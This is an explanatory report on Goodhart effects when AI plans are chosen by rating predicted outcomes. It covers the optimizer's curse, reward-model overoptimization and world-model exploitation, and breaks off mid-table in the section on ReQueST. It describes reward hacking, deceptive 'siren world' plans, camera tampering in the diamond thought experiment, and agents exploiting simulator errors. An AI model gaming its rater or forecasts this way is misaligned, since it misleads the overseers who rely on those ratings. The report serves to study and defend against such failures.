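# Goodhart effects when plans are selected by human approval of predicted outcomes

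## Choosing plans by rating their predicted outcomes

In some AI systems, built or proposed, the system generates several plans, a model predicts what each would lead to, a person rates the predictions, and the plan with the highest-rated prediction is carried out. People care about how good the real outcome will be, and the rating is only a proxy for that. A search for the highest-rated plan therefore also finds plans whose predictions look better than their outcomes turn out to be. This is a case of Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target.

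Suppose a town's lake is murky, and decades of factory waste have left toxins in the mud at the bottom. The town asks an AI system for a clean-up plan. The system's planner, the part that generates candidates, proposes fifty. A world model then forecasts the outcome of each one. A world model is a learned or hand-built model that predicts what will happen if someone carries out a given plan or action; *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) calls this a "simulator". Each forecast consists of a short video of the lake five years on and a table of the readings that the town's monitoring stations would report. The residents are the overseer, the person or group whose judgement decides, and they look at both and score each plan out of ten.

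One of the fifty plans is to spread a settling agent over the lake, which clears the water by dragging the silt to the bottom. The toxins stay in the mud and get into the fish, and the monitoring stations miss them because they sample surface water. Another plan is to dredge the mud, which removes the toxins, but the shoreline still looks like a building site in the video. Residents who judge by the video and the table may well pick the settling agent.

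People can rate fifty forecasts but not fifty thousand, so designers often train a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict how people would rate new cases, and use its predictions to search for plans. Reward hacking means getting a high score through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, mention a re-creation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed passing.

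*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this arrangement in a thought experiment about a building that guards a diamond. A learned model uses the camera feed and a candidate sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and a search looks for action sequences that lead to good-looking videos. One such sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

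Roboticists now build systems roughly like this, usually with an automatic score in place of the person. *Grounded World Model* (2026), for example, compares each predicted future with a written description of the task. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied a robot model that outputs sequences of actions together with predicted images of the result. They drew sixteen candidates at each of 48 decision points in simulated household tasks. Picking at random led to success 68.9% of the time, while always picking a candidate that would succeed, where there was one, gave 79.2%. The scores they tried, including judgements by a vision-language model, left much of that gap open. At 42 of the 48 points, the candidates all succeeded or all failed, so no rating could have changed the result.

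### Why ask people about forecasts at all

The obvious alternative is to write down what counts as a good outcome and let the system maximise that. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is easy for Go but hard for driving a car, because nobody can anticipate every behaviour that the written objective would have to cover. The residents would have the same trouble. They could draft a formula with weights for water clarity, fish stocks and cost, but leave out smell. They would still object at once to a plan if its forecast covered smell and showed the lake stinking every August.

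Forecasts also let people reject a bad plan before it does any harm. A system that learns by trial and error has to poison the lake at least once to learn that the residents object. Reddy and colleagues present this as a main advantage of their method, in which people label unsafe situations synthesised by a model so that the system can learn to avoid them without first entering them.

Christiano and colleagues imagine action sequences far too complex for a person to follow, but whose predicted consequences a person can still look at and judge. They worry that choosing such plans by their predicted consequences will be very effective, in which case someone may build systems that do this regardless of the risk.

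### What people rate, and what the rating is for

An overseer can rate a forecast outcome, as the residents do, but could also rate the proposed action. The residents would then read the engineering proposal and perhaps ask a chemist what a settling agent does to toxins. *Osprey* (2025) describes a working example, a framework for running a particle accelerator with AI agents. The system writes out its complete plan before executing any of it, and the operators can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Approval-directed agents also depend on ratings of actions, since they take the action they expect the overseer would rate highest after reflection. The overseer can also wait and rate the actual outcome. The residents would then be looking at the real lake, so no forecast could mislead them, but by then the town would have spent the money and the toxins would be in the fish.

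Whatever the overseer rates, the system can use the rating to pick a plan at decision time or to train a policy, the part of an AI system that turns situations into actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) divides the field in the same way, into planning with imagined futures and training a policy inside them. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) trains a policy. Its agent practises on sequences that the world model generates, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to get more reward from a learned reward model.

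A mistake in the ratings can affect more lakes if the ratings are used to train a policy. If the residents overrate clear water and the system uses their ratings once, to pick one plan, one lake is cleaned badly. If the ratings train a policy, the system may come to favour settling agents at every lake it handles, including lakes whose forecasts nobody looked at.

### True value, approval and the error between them

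U is the true value of a plan, meaning how good its real outcome would be by the overseer's own standards if everything were known. A is the plan's approval rating, the score that the overseer gives the forecast or that a reward model predicts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a similar notation, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy. In this report, the discrepancy is A − U, the total error, which is positive when the plan looks better than it is.

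Two quite different things can go wrong between U and A, and it helps to have a quantity in the middle. Let R be the rating that the same overseer would give to an accurate record of the real outcome, in the same form as the forecast. For the lake, that means a real video shot five years later and the real table of readings. Then

A − U = (A − R) + (R − U).

The first bracket is the forecast error, which would vanish if the world model were perfect. The second is the rating error, which would remain because the overseer misjudges what the record shows or the record leaves something out. If a reward model does the rating, the second bracket also includes its errors in predicting the overseer's ratings.

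Some invented scores for the two lake plans:

| Plan | A | R | U | Forecast error (A − R) | Rating error (R − U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling agent | 9 | 8 | 3 | +1 | +5 |
| Dredging | 6 | 7 | 8 | −1 | −1 |

The world model slightly overestimated how long the water would stay clear, but most of the settling agent's error is rating error, because the residents would have been nearly as pleased with the real video. In the diamond case, if the camera really would show a diamond on its pedestal, the forecast is exactly right and all of the error is rating error, so a better world model would not reduce it.

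Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, ran an experiment that nearly measures the two parts separately. They used five short candidate action sequences for a simulated robot arm at each of 384 starting points. Each candidate had both an imagined video from a world model and a recording of what the arm did. For U they used a score computed from the simulator's own data, covering progress, correctness, handling, stability and safety. They then trained reward models on different inputs and counted how often each model's top choice was actually the best of the five. This happened 30% of the time with only the starting image, the instruction and the actions, 33% with imagined video, and 51% with recorded video. The gap between 33% and 51% is roughly the loss due to forecast error, and the misses that remain with recorded video come from the rating. The experiment matches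 the formula above only loosely, since each kind of input had its own trained rater and none of the raters was a person, but neither kind of error looks negligible.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary statistics that had a stable relationship with it. Thomas and Uminsky recount that in most cases the relationship broke down once the statistic became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Marilyn Strathern's more popular wording, from 1997, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

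A Goodhart effect is the weakening or reversal of the link between a measure and what it stands for, once someone makes choices to raise the measure. If the link is only weakened, the measure can be a poor guide to single choices and still give better results on average than ignoring it. Kong and colleagues used a predicted score to decide whether to replace existing robot trajectories with new candidates. Of the 310 replacements, 219 were worse than the original. Yet average quality over all 384 starting points rose slightly, from 0.444 to 0.460, because the good replacements gained more than the bad ones lost.

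*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link can fail. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests that these tend to appear roughly in the order below as the search for a high score gets stronger.

In **regressional** Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure selects for both the goal and the noise. Suppose twenty dredging plans are about equally good and each forecast is off by some random amount. The top-rated plan probably has the forecast that erred most in its favour. Demski and Garrabrant equate this with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, this effect occurs with every inexact measure.

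In **causal** Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not raise the goal. The same factory outflow brought silt and toxins into the lake, so for years clear water was a fair sign of safe water. The settling agent removes the silt but leaves the toxins, so clear water no longer indicates safe water. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel for chatbots. If informative answers happen to be longer, a reward model may learn to score length, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

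In **extremal** Goodhart, the link between the measure and the goal held over the range people had observed but fails outside it. The residents have seen lakes from muddy to fairly clear, and within that range clearer lakes were healthier. A plan that kills everything in the water could make their lake clearer than any they have seen. Demski and Garrabrant find this variant especially worrying because a weak search may show no sign of it. The measure works well until the search is strong enough to reach the unfamiliar region, where it can fail suddenly.

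In the **adversarial** variant, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals. Suppose the firm that sells the settling agent learns that forecasts will decide the contract, so it gives the world model's developers field data from the sites where its product performed best. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a powerful search can also find an adversary without any outside agent, because a large enough space of candidates is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside in 2022 on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for more capable ones.

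*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use, and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, sorts the causes differently. The complaint about "regressional" seems fair as history, since the central banks' problem was a relationship that broke under pressure, whereas noise is there from the start. But noise is still a problem for anyone choosing the top plan out of thousands, whatever it is called. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, as they do with the settling agent. That plan fools the residents because clear water used to mean safe water, and it may also rank above the other clear-water plans because of a forecast error in its favor.

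## How picking the highest-rated plan magnifies errors

Even if the residents' overestimates and underestimates cancel out across all the plans anyone might propose, the plan they pick will tend to disappoint them, because overestimated plans are more likely to be rated highest. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler proved it in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) for decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several options and a client takes the one with the highest estimate.

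*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a textbook example with three options that are all worth 0. The errors in the estimates average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects about 0.85 on average and gets 0. With thirty options, the average disappointment is about 2.

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, since the best option then often gets the highest rating. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report a disappointment of 0.54 when the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. Their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error.

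### A worked example with a hundred plans

Let e be the total error, so that A = U + e. Assume that across the plans the planner generates, U and e are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A true value of 0 means an average plan. The planner generates 100 plans, and the residents choose the one with the highest rating.

The variances of U and e add up, so the ratings have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The top rating therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. A standard formula for normal variables with mean 0 gives the average true value of plans with a given rating:

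E[U | A] = A × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e)).

Both variances are 1 here, so the average true value is half the rating, about 1.77, and the other half is error. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Number of plans | Standard deviation of the error | Winner's expected rating | Winner's expected true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
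| 100 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Going from 10 plans to 100 increases the overstatement, but the residents still end up with a better lake. They would have got 2.51 if their ratings had been perfect, and 0 by picking at random. In the bottom row, where the ratings are noisier, the winning plan is rated much higher (5.61 against 3.55) but is actually worse. A town that compared two AI systems by the ratings of their winning plans would therefore choose the system with the less reliable forecasts.

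Selection also happens when there is only one plan and the town adopts it only if it looks better than doing nothing. Suppose the plan would make things worse by exactly one standard deviation of the error. The town will usually reject it. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that when such a change is accepted, its measured gain overstates the true gain by about 1.5 standard deviations on average.

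### Correcting the ratings

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, which is what the client believed about the options before seeing the estimates. Bayes' rule then lowers high estimates, especially less reliable ones. In the worked example, the prior is that true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correction halves every rating, so a plan rated 3.55 gets a corrected value of about 1.77, which is what the residents will receive on average.

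They would still pick the same plan, because halving every rating leaves the order unchanged. The correction changes the choice only when some ratings are more reliable than others. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of the number of coins inside. One label reads 50 and is very reliable. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest reads 60. The box labelled 50 is therefore the best choice. Similarly, the town might mark down a new chemical treatment more than dredging if engineers have dredged hundreds of lakes and know how far off their forecasts tend to be.

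To apply the correction, the town has to know how large the errors are. If it assumes a standard deviation of 1 when it is actually 2, it will correct a rating of 5.61 to 2.80, but the plan will be worth 1.12 on average. Finding the right figure requires records of past forecasts and their outcomes, which for lakes means waiting years. The prior can also be wrong. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), on online experiments, warns that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when people report only the winners. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that the correction may just hide old mistakes in a new set of estimates. This is a real problem when nobody has measured the errors, although even a rough correction removes some of the bias.

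How much selection magnifies errors also depends on the shape of the error distribution. The formula above assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are under a normal distribution.

### Adding a few deceptive plans

The next example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The plans are as before, with an error standard deviation of 1, except that one plan in 1,000 is deceptive, with a rating of 6 and a true value of −10. Such a plan might use a settling agent that makes the water clear but poisons everyone who eats the fish. Discussions of AI alignment use the terms "siren worlds" or "marketing worlds" for futures that look good on inspection but are bad.

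Across all plans, the deceptive ones lower the average true value by only 0.01, and the correlation between rating and true value falls from 0.71 to 0.63. To find the effect on the winner, start with the probability that n candidates include at least one deceptive plan, which is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. An ordinary plan gets a rating above 6 only about once in 90,000 times, so it is close enough to assume that a deceptive plan wins whenever there is one. If there is none, the winner is worth what it was worth before. With 100 candidates, the probability is 9.5% and the expected true value is

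0.905 × 1.77 + 0.095 × (−10) ≈ 0.65.

| Number of plans | Chance of a deceptive plan | Winner's true value if there is none | Winner's expected true value | Winner's expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 1.44 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 0.65 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.29 | −5.5 | 5.5 |

The expected true value peaks at around 30 candidates and then falls, while the expected rating keeps rising. Small trials would probably not reveal the problem. If the town ran twenty searches with ten candidates each, it would have only an 18% chance of seeing a deceptive plan.

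Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Whether or Where?*. If only the top fraction δ of the ratings is faulty, the fault changes the winner's expected value by at most n × δ times the full range of possible values, where n is the number of plans compared. A defect in one plan out of 1,000 therefore has little effect at n = 10 unless the loss is enormous, but it can dominate the result at n = 1,000.

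The Bayesian correction from the previous example would not help here, because it would turn the rating of 6 into a predicted value of 3 and the town would still choose the plan. A town that knew about the deceptive plans would correct the same rating to nearly −10 and choose a different one.

### Why the tails decide the result

As the number of candidates n grows, the selected plan comes from further out in the upper tail of the ratings. With 64 candidates, it comes from the top 1% of ratings about half the time. The outcome then depends on how good the highest-rated plans are, and a rating can be accurate for nearly all plans but useless for those.

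Suppose two plans are both rated 6, but one is truly worth 1 and the other 0. The rating overstates the better plan's value by 5 and the worse plan's by 6. How strongly a rating of 6 is evidence that a plan is worth 1 rather than 0 depends on how much rarer an error of 6 is than an error of 5. The table shows the strength of this evidence for three kinds of error, and repeats the comparison for two plans rated 51.

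| Error distribution | Better plan's advantage at a rating of 6 | Advantage at a rating of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 245 times likelier | Astronomically likelier |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | 2.7 times likelier | 2.7 times likelier |
| Power law, density falling with the fourth power | 2.1 times likelier | 1.08 times likelier |

If rating errors are normally distributed, the higher a plan's rating, the stronger the evidence that the plan is good. This fails when errors follow a power law, because very large errors are then common enough that an extreme rating is nearly all error. A bad plan could have received that rating about as easily as a good one, so the rating is almost no evidence that the plan is good.

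*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* analyses the case where the error is independent of the true value. With normal errors, the correlation between rating and true value among the top-rated plans falls very slowly towards zero, and stricter selection keeps raising the true value. With exponential errors and true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true value rises and then levels off, so further selection neither helps nor harms. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, the true value first rises and then drops back to that of an average plan, and the correlation among the top-rated plans turns negative. They call this a strong Goodhart's law.

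The negative correlation arises because, under a power law, an error that exceeds a large threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. A worse plan needs a larger error to reach the top group, so if it gets there, it tends to overshoot by more and end up with a higher rating than the good plans.

For power-law errors, they give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If ratings and true values have a correlation of 0.9, which most people would consider excellent, keeping fewer than the top 49% of plans can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is less strict if true values also have thick tails, because some plans are then so good that their ratings stand out from the errors. If the tail of true values is thicker than the tail of the errors, selecting harder keeps yielding better plans.

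At worst, independent errors make the highest-rated plan only as good as a random pick, however thick their tails. In the example with deceptive plans, the result was far worse, at −5.5, because the large errors all belonged to terrible plans. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but the expected true value still goes to minus infinity because the error's tail is thicker for worse plans.

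Gui and colleagues show that even normal errors, which don't have thick tails, can cause the true value of the chosen plan to eventually fall as candidates are added, if the errors' spread is largest for the worst plans. In one of their simulations where this happened, the rating still put pairs of candidates in the right order 83% of the time. It seems plausible that real plans also have larger errors when they are worse. An unusual way of cleaning a lake is harder to forecast than a familiar one, and it may also be more likely to go badly wrong.

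### Estimating when more candidates start to hurt

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) derives a formula for the number of candidates at which picking the highest-rated one starts to magnify errors. The formula applies to problems whose answers are either right or wrong, such as mathematics questions, with a reward model that scores each answer. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

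Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The two highest scores are therefore about equal when

μ₁ + σ₁√(2 ln n) = μ₂ + σ₂√(2 ln n),

and solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) ).

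The formula applies when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Right answers tend to win when there are few candidates, but as the number grows, the difference in spread outweighs the difference in means and the highest-scoring wrong answer overtakes them. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, n* is exp(1/0.18), or about 259.

That number is very sensitive to its inputs. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2 instead of 0.3, n* rises to about 268,000, and if they differ by 0.4, it falls to 23. Estimating the standard deviations from a few dozen scores can therefore easily make n* wrong by a factor of a thousand.

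The formula also assumes independent candidates and ignores how many of them are right. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), √(2 ln n) is an upper bound on the expected maximum of n standard normal draws and is close to that maximum only when n is large. At n = 259 the rule gives 3.3, while the true average is about 2.8. With exact averages, the two highest scores in this example are equal at around 1,400 candidates. Yano and colleagues present n* as a rough scale rather than the best number of candidates, although it was close to the best number in their simulations.

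The curve of true value against n can turn more than once. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows, the true value either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, which looks too strong as a general claim. If most of the top 1% of candidates by score are bad but the top 0.01% are good, the true value will fall as n passes 100 and recover once n reaches the tens of thousands. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result that allows for this case. They show that the curve has at most as many turns as the relation between a candidate's rank and its average true value.

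### Experiments with a stand-in for the human judge

People started to measure these effects carefully in 2022. This had been too expensive because tracing a whole curve takes an enormous number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided the problem by using a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of the human. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used it to label 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then used a proxy to pick the best of n answers and checked the gold model's score for that answer.

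The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. To describe the curve, they measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the distribution of generated ones. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With d as the square root of this number, the gold score followed

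R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. They settled on this formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

If the proxy's errors had been independent and normal, as in the first worked example, the gold score could only have risen with the proxy score. It fell, so the errors must have had thicker tails or depended on the quality of the answer.

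In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran a larger version to test how much further one can search when the proxy is trained on more comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates per question. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises from about 2.5 at 600 comparisons, their smallest set, to 3.6 at 300,000, their largest. If the trend continued, another improvement of the same size would take over a billion comparisons. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fits almost equally well, and by that fit it would take 150 million. The pattern also held when they added realistic noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

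### Experiments with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, researchers can check the highest-rated answer directly, without a gold model. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a text generator. Right answers scored higher on average, but with most of the reward models they tested, wrong answers' scores often varied more, which is the condition for n* to exist. Accuracy rose more slowly than it would have with a perfect judge, and in some cases it levelled off or fell.

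Reversals seem to be less common than this might suggest, at least in small searches. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, giving 65 combinations, with up to 32 candidates. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing Python programs. One of those six models, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two candidates and had lost about 6 percentage points of correctness by 32. For three others, selection reduced correctness from the start, with losses of 8 to 17 points. The remaining combinations showed no such problem, but Gui and colleagues stress that a curve still rising at 32 candidates could turn down at any larger number.

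In a separate test with up to 256 candidates, an apparently small change moved the turning point. When Gui and colleagues gave one reward model only the answers to a set of mathematics problems, the best number of candidates dropped from 64 to 4, and correctness was 6 points below its peak by 256. The unfamiliar format may have been responsible, rather than the missing questions, because there was no clear decline when they masked the question but kept the usual conversation format.

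Hu and Tang tested the optimizer's curse itself by having language models improve their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the system scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. They measured the true value as accuracy on 600 questions that were not used in the selection. Their formula for the overstatement multiplies the standard deviation of the scores by the share of their variance that is due to error, and by the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For the hundred lake plans, this gives 1.41 × 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.77, as before.

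The formula predicted well on average. For changes accepted in the first round, the scores overstated the gain by 9.1 percentage points when the system used 16 questions, compared with a predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, the overstatement was 3.2 points, compared with a predicted 3.8. The formula was much less accurate for individual tasks. In one case with 16 questions, the overstatement was 12.9 points, compared with a predicted 7.0, and in another it was 1.9, compared with a predicted 5.9.

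Reusing the same questions in every round also inflated the final versions' scores. In a preregistered study, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the real accuracy with 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above with 256.

### What carries over to rating forecasts

These experiments all scored text or instructions rather than the forecast outcomes of plans, but the arithmetic of selection is the same. Gui and colleagues show that the result of best-of-n depends only on how average true value varies with a candidate's rank in the ratings, so it doesn't matter whether the candidates are computer programs or plans for a lake. The residents should therefore expect the winning plan to fall short of its rating, and by more if they consider more plans or use noisier forecasts.

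The measured curves are a weaker guide. When a gold model stands in for the human, its judgement is correct by definition, so the experiment measures only the proxy's failure to imitate that model. In the lake example, most of the settling agent's overestimate came from the residents' own misjudgement of clear water. A reward model that imitated the residents perfectly would repeat their mistake, and no gold-model experiment would detect it. Tests with checkable answers are better in this respect because the standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

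Plans also have forecast error, unlike a chatbot's answer, which people can read in full. If the forecast error and the rating error are independent, the one with the thicker tail determines how often the total error is extreme. So improving the reward model may barely improve the top-rated plans if the world model occasionally makes very large errors.

Some forecast errors don't affect which plan is chosen. If the world model makes the water a little too clear in every video, all the ratings go up together and the order stays the same. But if it overestimates how well one type of treatment works, every plan of that type benefits, and the town can't rely on the mistakes cancelling out. Hu and Tang model the two kinds of error separately, with one that all candidates share and another that is specific to each.

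A bad plan can also do more harm than a wrong answer in a text experiment. A mathematics answer scores 0 if wrong and 1 if right, so even the worst ratings can't push accuracy below zero, whereas a plan for a lake can leave things much worse than they were. Picking bad candidates at a rate that lowers accuracy by only a few points in a text experiment could be disastrous in a real town.

Who rates the plans also matters, because a reward model can rate far more of them than people can. If one plan in a thousand is deceptive and the residents rate fifty, the chance that they see a deceptive one is about 5%. If a reward model screens 50,000, there will almost certainly be several. A planner that steers towards high ratings could find one after far fewer attempts, so n would be too low a measure of how hard it has searched. Quantilizers, pessimistic selection and KL penalties all limit that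 search, but choosing the right limit requires knowing roughly where the curve turns. Researchers could find this out in the text experiments by checking thousands of answers, but the town would have to clean many lakes and wait five years for each result.

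## Errors in the forecast, and learning from ratings of imagined behaviour

Even if the residents rated every real lake correctly, they could still approve a terrible plan, because the forecast may show something that will not happen. All of the error would then be forecast error, A − R.

A world model learns from records of what followed past actions, so it tends to be accurate where there are many records and unreliable where there are few. Suppose the records cover hundreds of lakes that received up to ten tonnes of an enzyme that breaks down toxins. For a plan that uses 200 tonnes, the model has to extrapolate. If it predicts a dead lake, the plan gets a low rating and the town drops it, but if it predicts a spotless lake, the town may choose the plan.

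Many planners repeatedly adjust a plan to raise its predicted rating, instead of only choosing among finished plans, and this can lead them to the doses that the model overestimates most. According to the 2026 survey *World Models*, training methods that follow the model's own gradients (the directions in which small changes raise the predicted score) can be highly efficient but are also more vulnerable to the model's errors. Errors also build up over long plans, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state.

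### A game agent that exploited its simulator

The best-known case is in *World Models* (2018), where Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a world model on the recordings, and then trained the agent entirely inside that model.

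In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent made it vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such an agent usually visits states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. Their agent also had access to the model's internal state, which made its weaknesses easier to find.

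Their defence was to make the simulator less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each predicted frame, and they trained agents at five temperatures:

| Temperature | Average score in the world model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
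| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent was almost perfect in the simulator and slightly worse than random play in the real game. This failure is simpler than the vanishing fireballs. With so little randomness, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn. The agent that did best in the real game was trained in a simulator that was harder than the game. Simulated scores keep falling as the temperature rises, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find the best temperature.

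Much better world models still have this weakness. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained a humanoid robot to grasp and lift a box, using a video-generating world model with 1.4 billion parameters. In one exploit, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the simulated box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

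To repair the model, they ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where the box did not move, and retrained the model on the recordings. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 7 of 10 for a policy that imitated human demonstrations. World-VLA-Loop, another robot-training method, also feeds the updated policy's runs back into its world model. The reason, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), is that a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits.

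### How far ahead an imperfect model can safely plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that more accurate models do not remove the problem entirely. It defines a world model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in reality. If a planner can vary its policy continuously, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or ranks them all equally. This holds even if the planner considers only policies that are close to the best.

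The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the two policies may be almost equally good. So the paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before a serious mistake in the ranking becomes possible. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of any event at the next step. Let ε be the largest mistake the designers will tolerate, where a mistake larger than ε means that the model prefers one policy by more than ε while the other is really better by more than ε. The longest safe horizon, in steps, is

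H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If the probabilities are off by at most 0.01 and the designers tolerate a mistake worth one step's full reward (ε = 1), H is 11. Reducing the error to 0.0001 raises H to 101, so the model has to become a hundred times more accurate for the planner to look about ten times further ahead. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a planner that looks further may never encounter a bad pair of policies. But a clean-up plan with a five-year forecast is far from meeting the conditions for ruling out such a pair.

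### ReQueST: asking people about imagined behaviour

World models can also help designers find out what people want before an agent acts. Reddy and colleagues do this with ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). The method generates imagined behaviour for a user to label, trains a reward model on the labels, and then plans with that reward model.

An agent first acts at random in a training environment. ReQueST uses the recordings to train a generative model of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). The likelihood of a trajectory is

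p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The first factor measures how plausible the starting state is. Each later factor measures how plausibly a state follows from the previous state and action. Together, the later factors are the world model.

The reward model averages the predictions of four neural networks that start from different random settings. Each network classifies a step as good, unsafe or neutral, and each class has a fixed reward (for example, 1, −10 and 0 respectively).

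ReQueST then searches for trajectories that would be useful to ask about. It uses four criteria and synthesises a separate trajectory for each:

| Criterion | Quantity to maximise | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, Jᵤ | Average KL divergence between each network's prediction and the average of all four | Get labels that are likely to change the reward model |
| High reward, J₊ | Sum of the predicted rewards | Find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly |
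| Low reward, J₋ | −J₊ | Add examples of unsafe behaviour, which ordinary data rarely contain |
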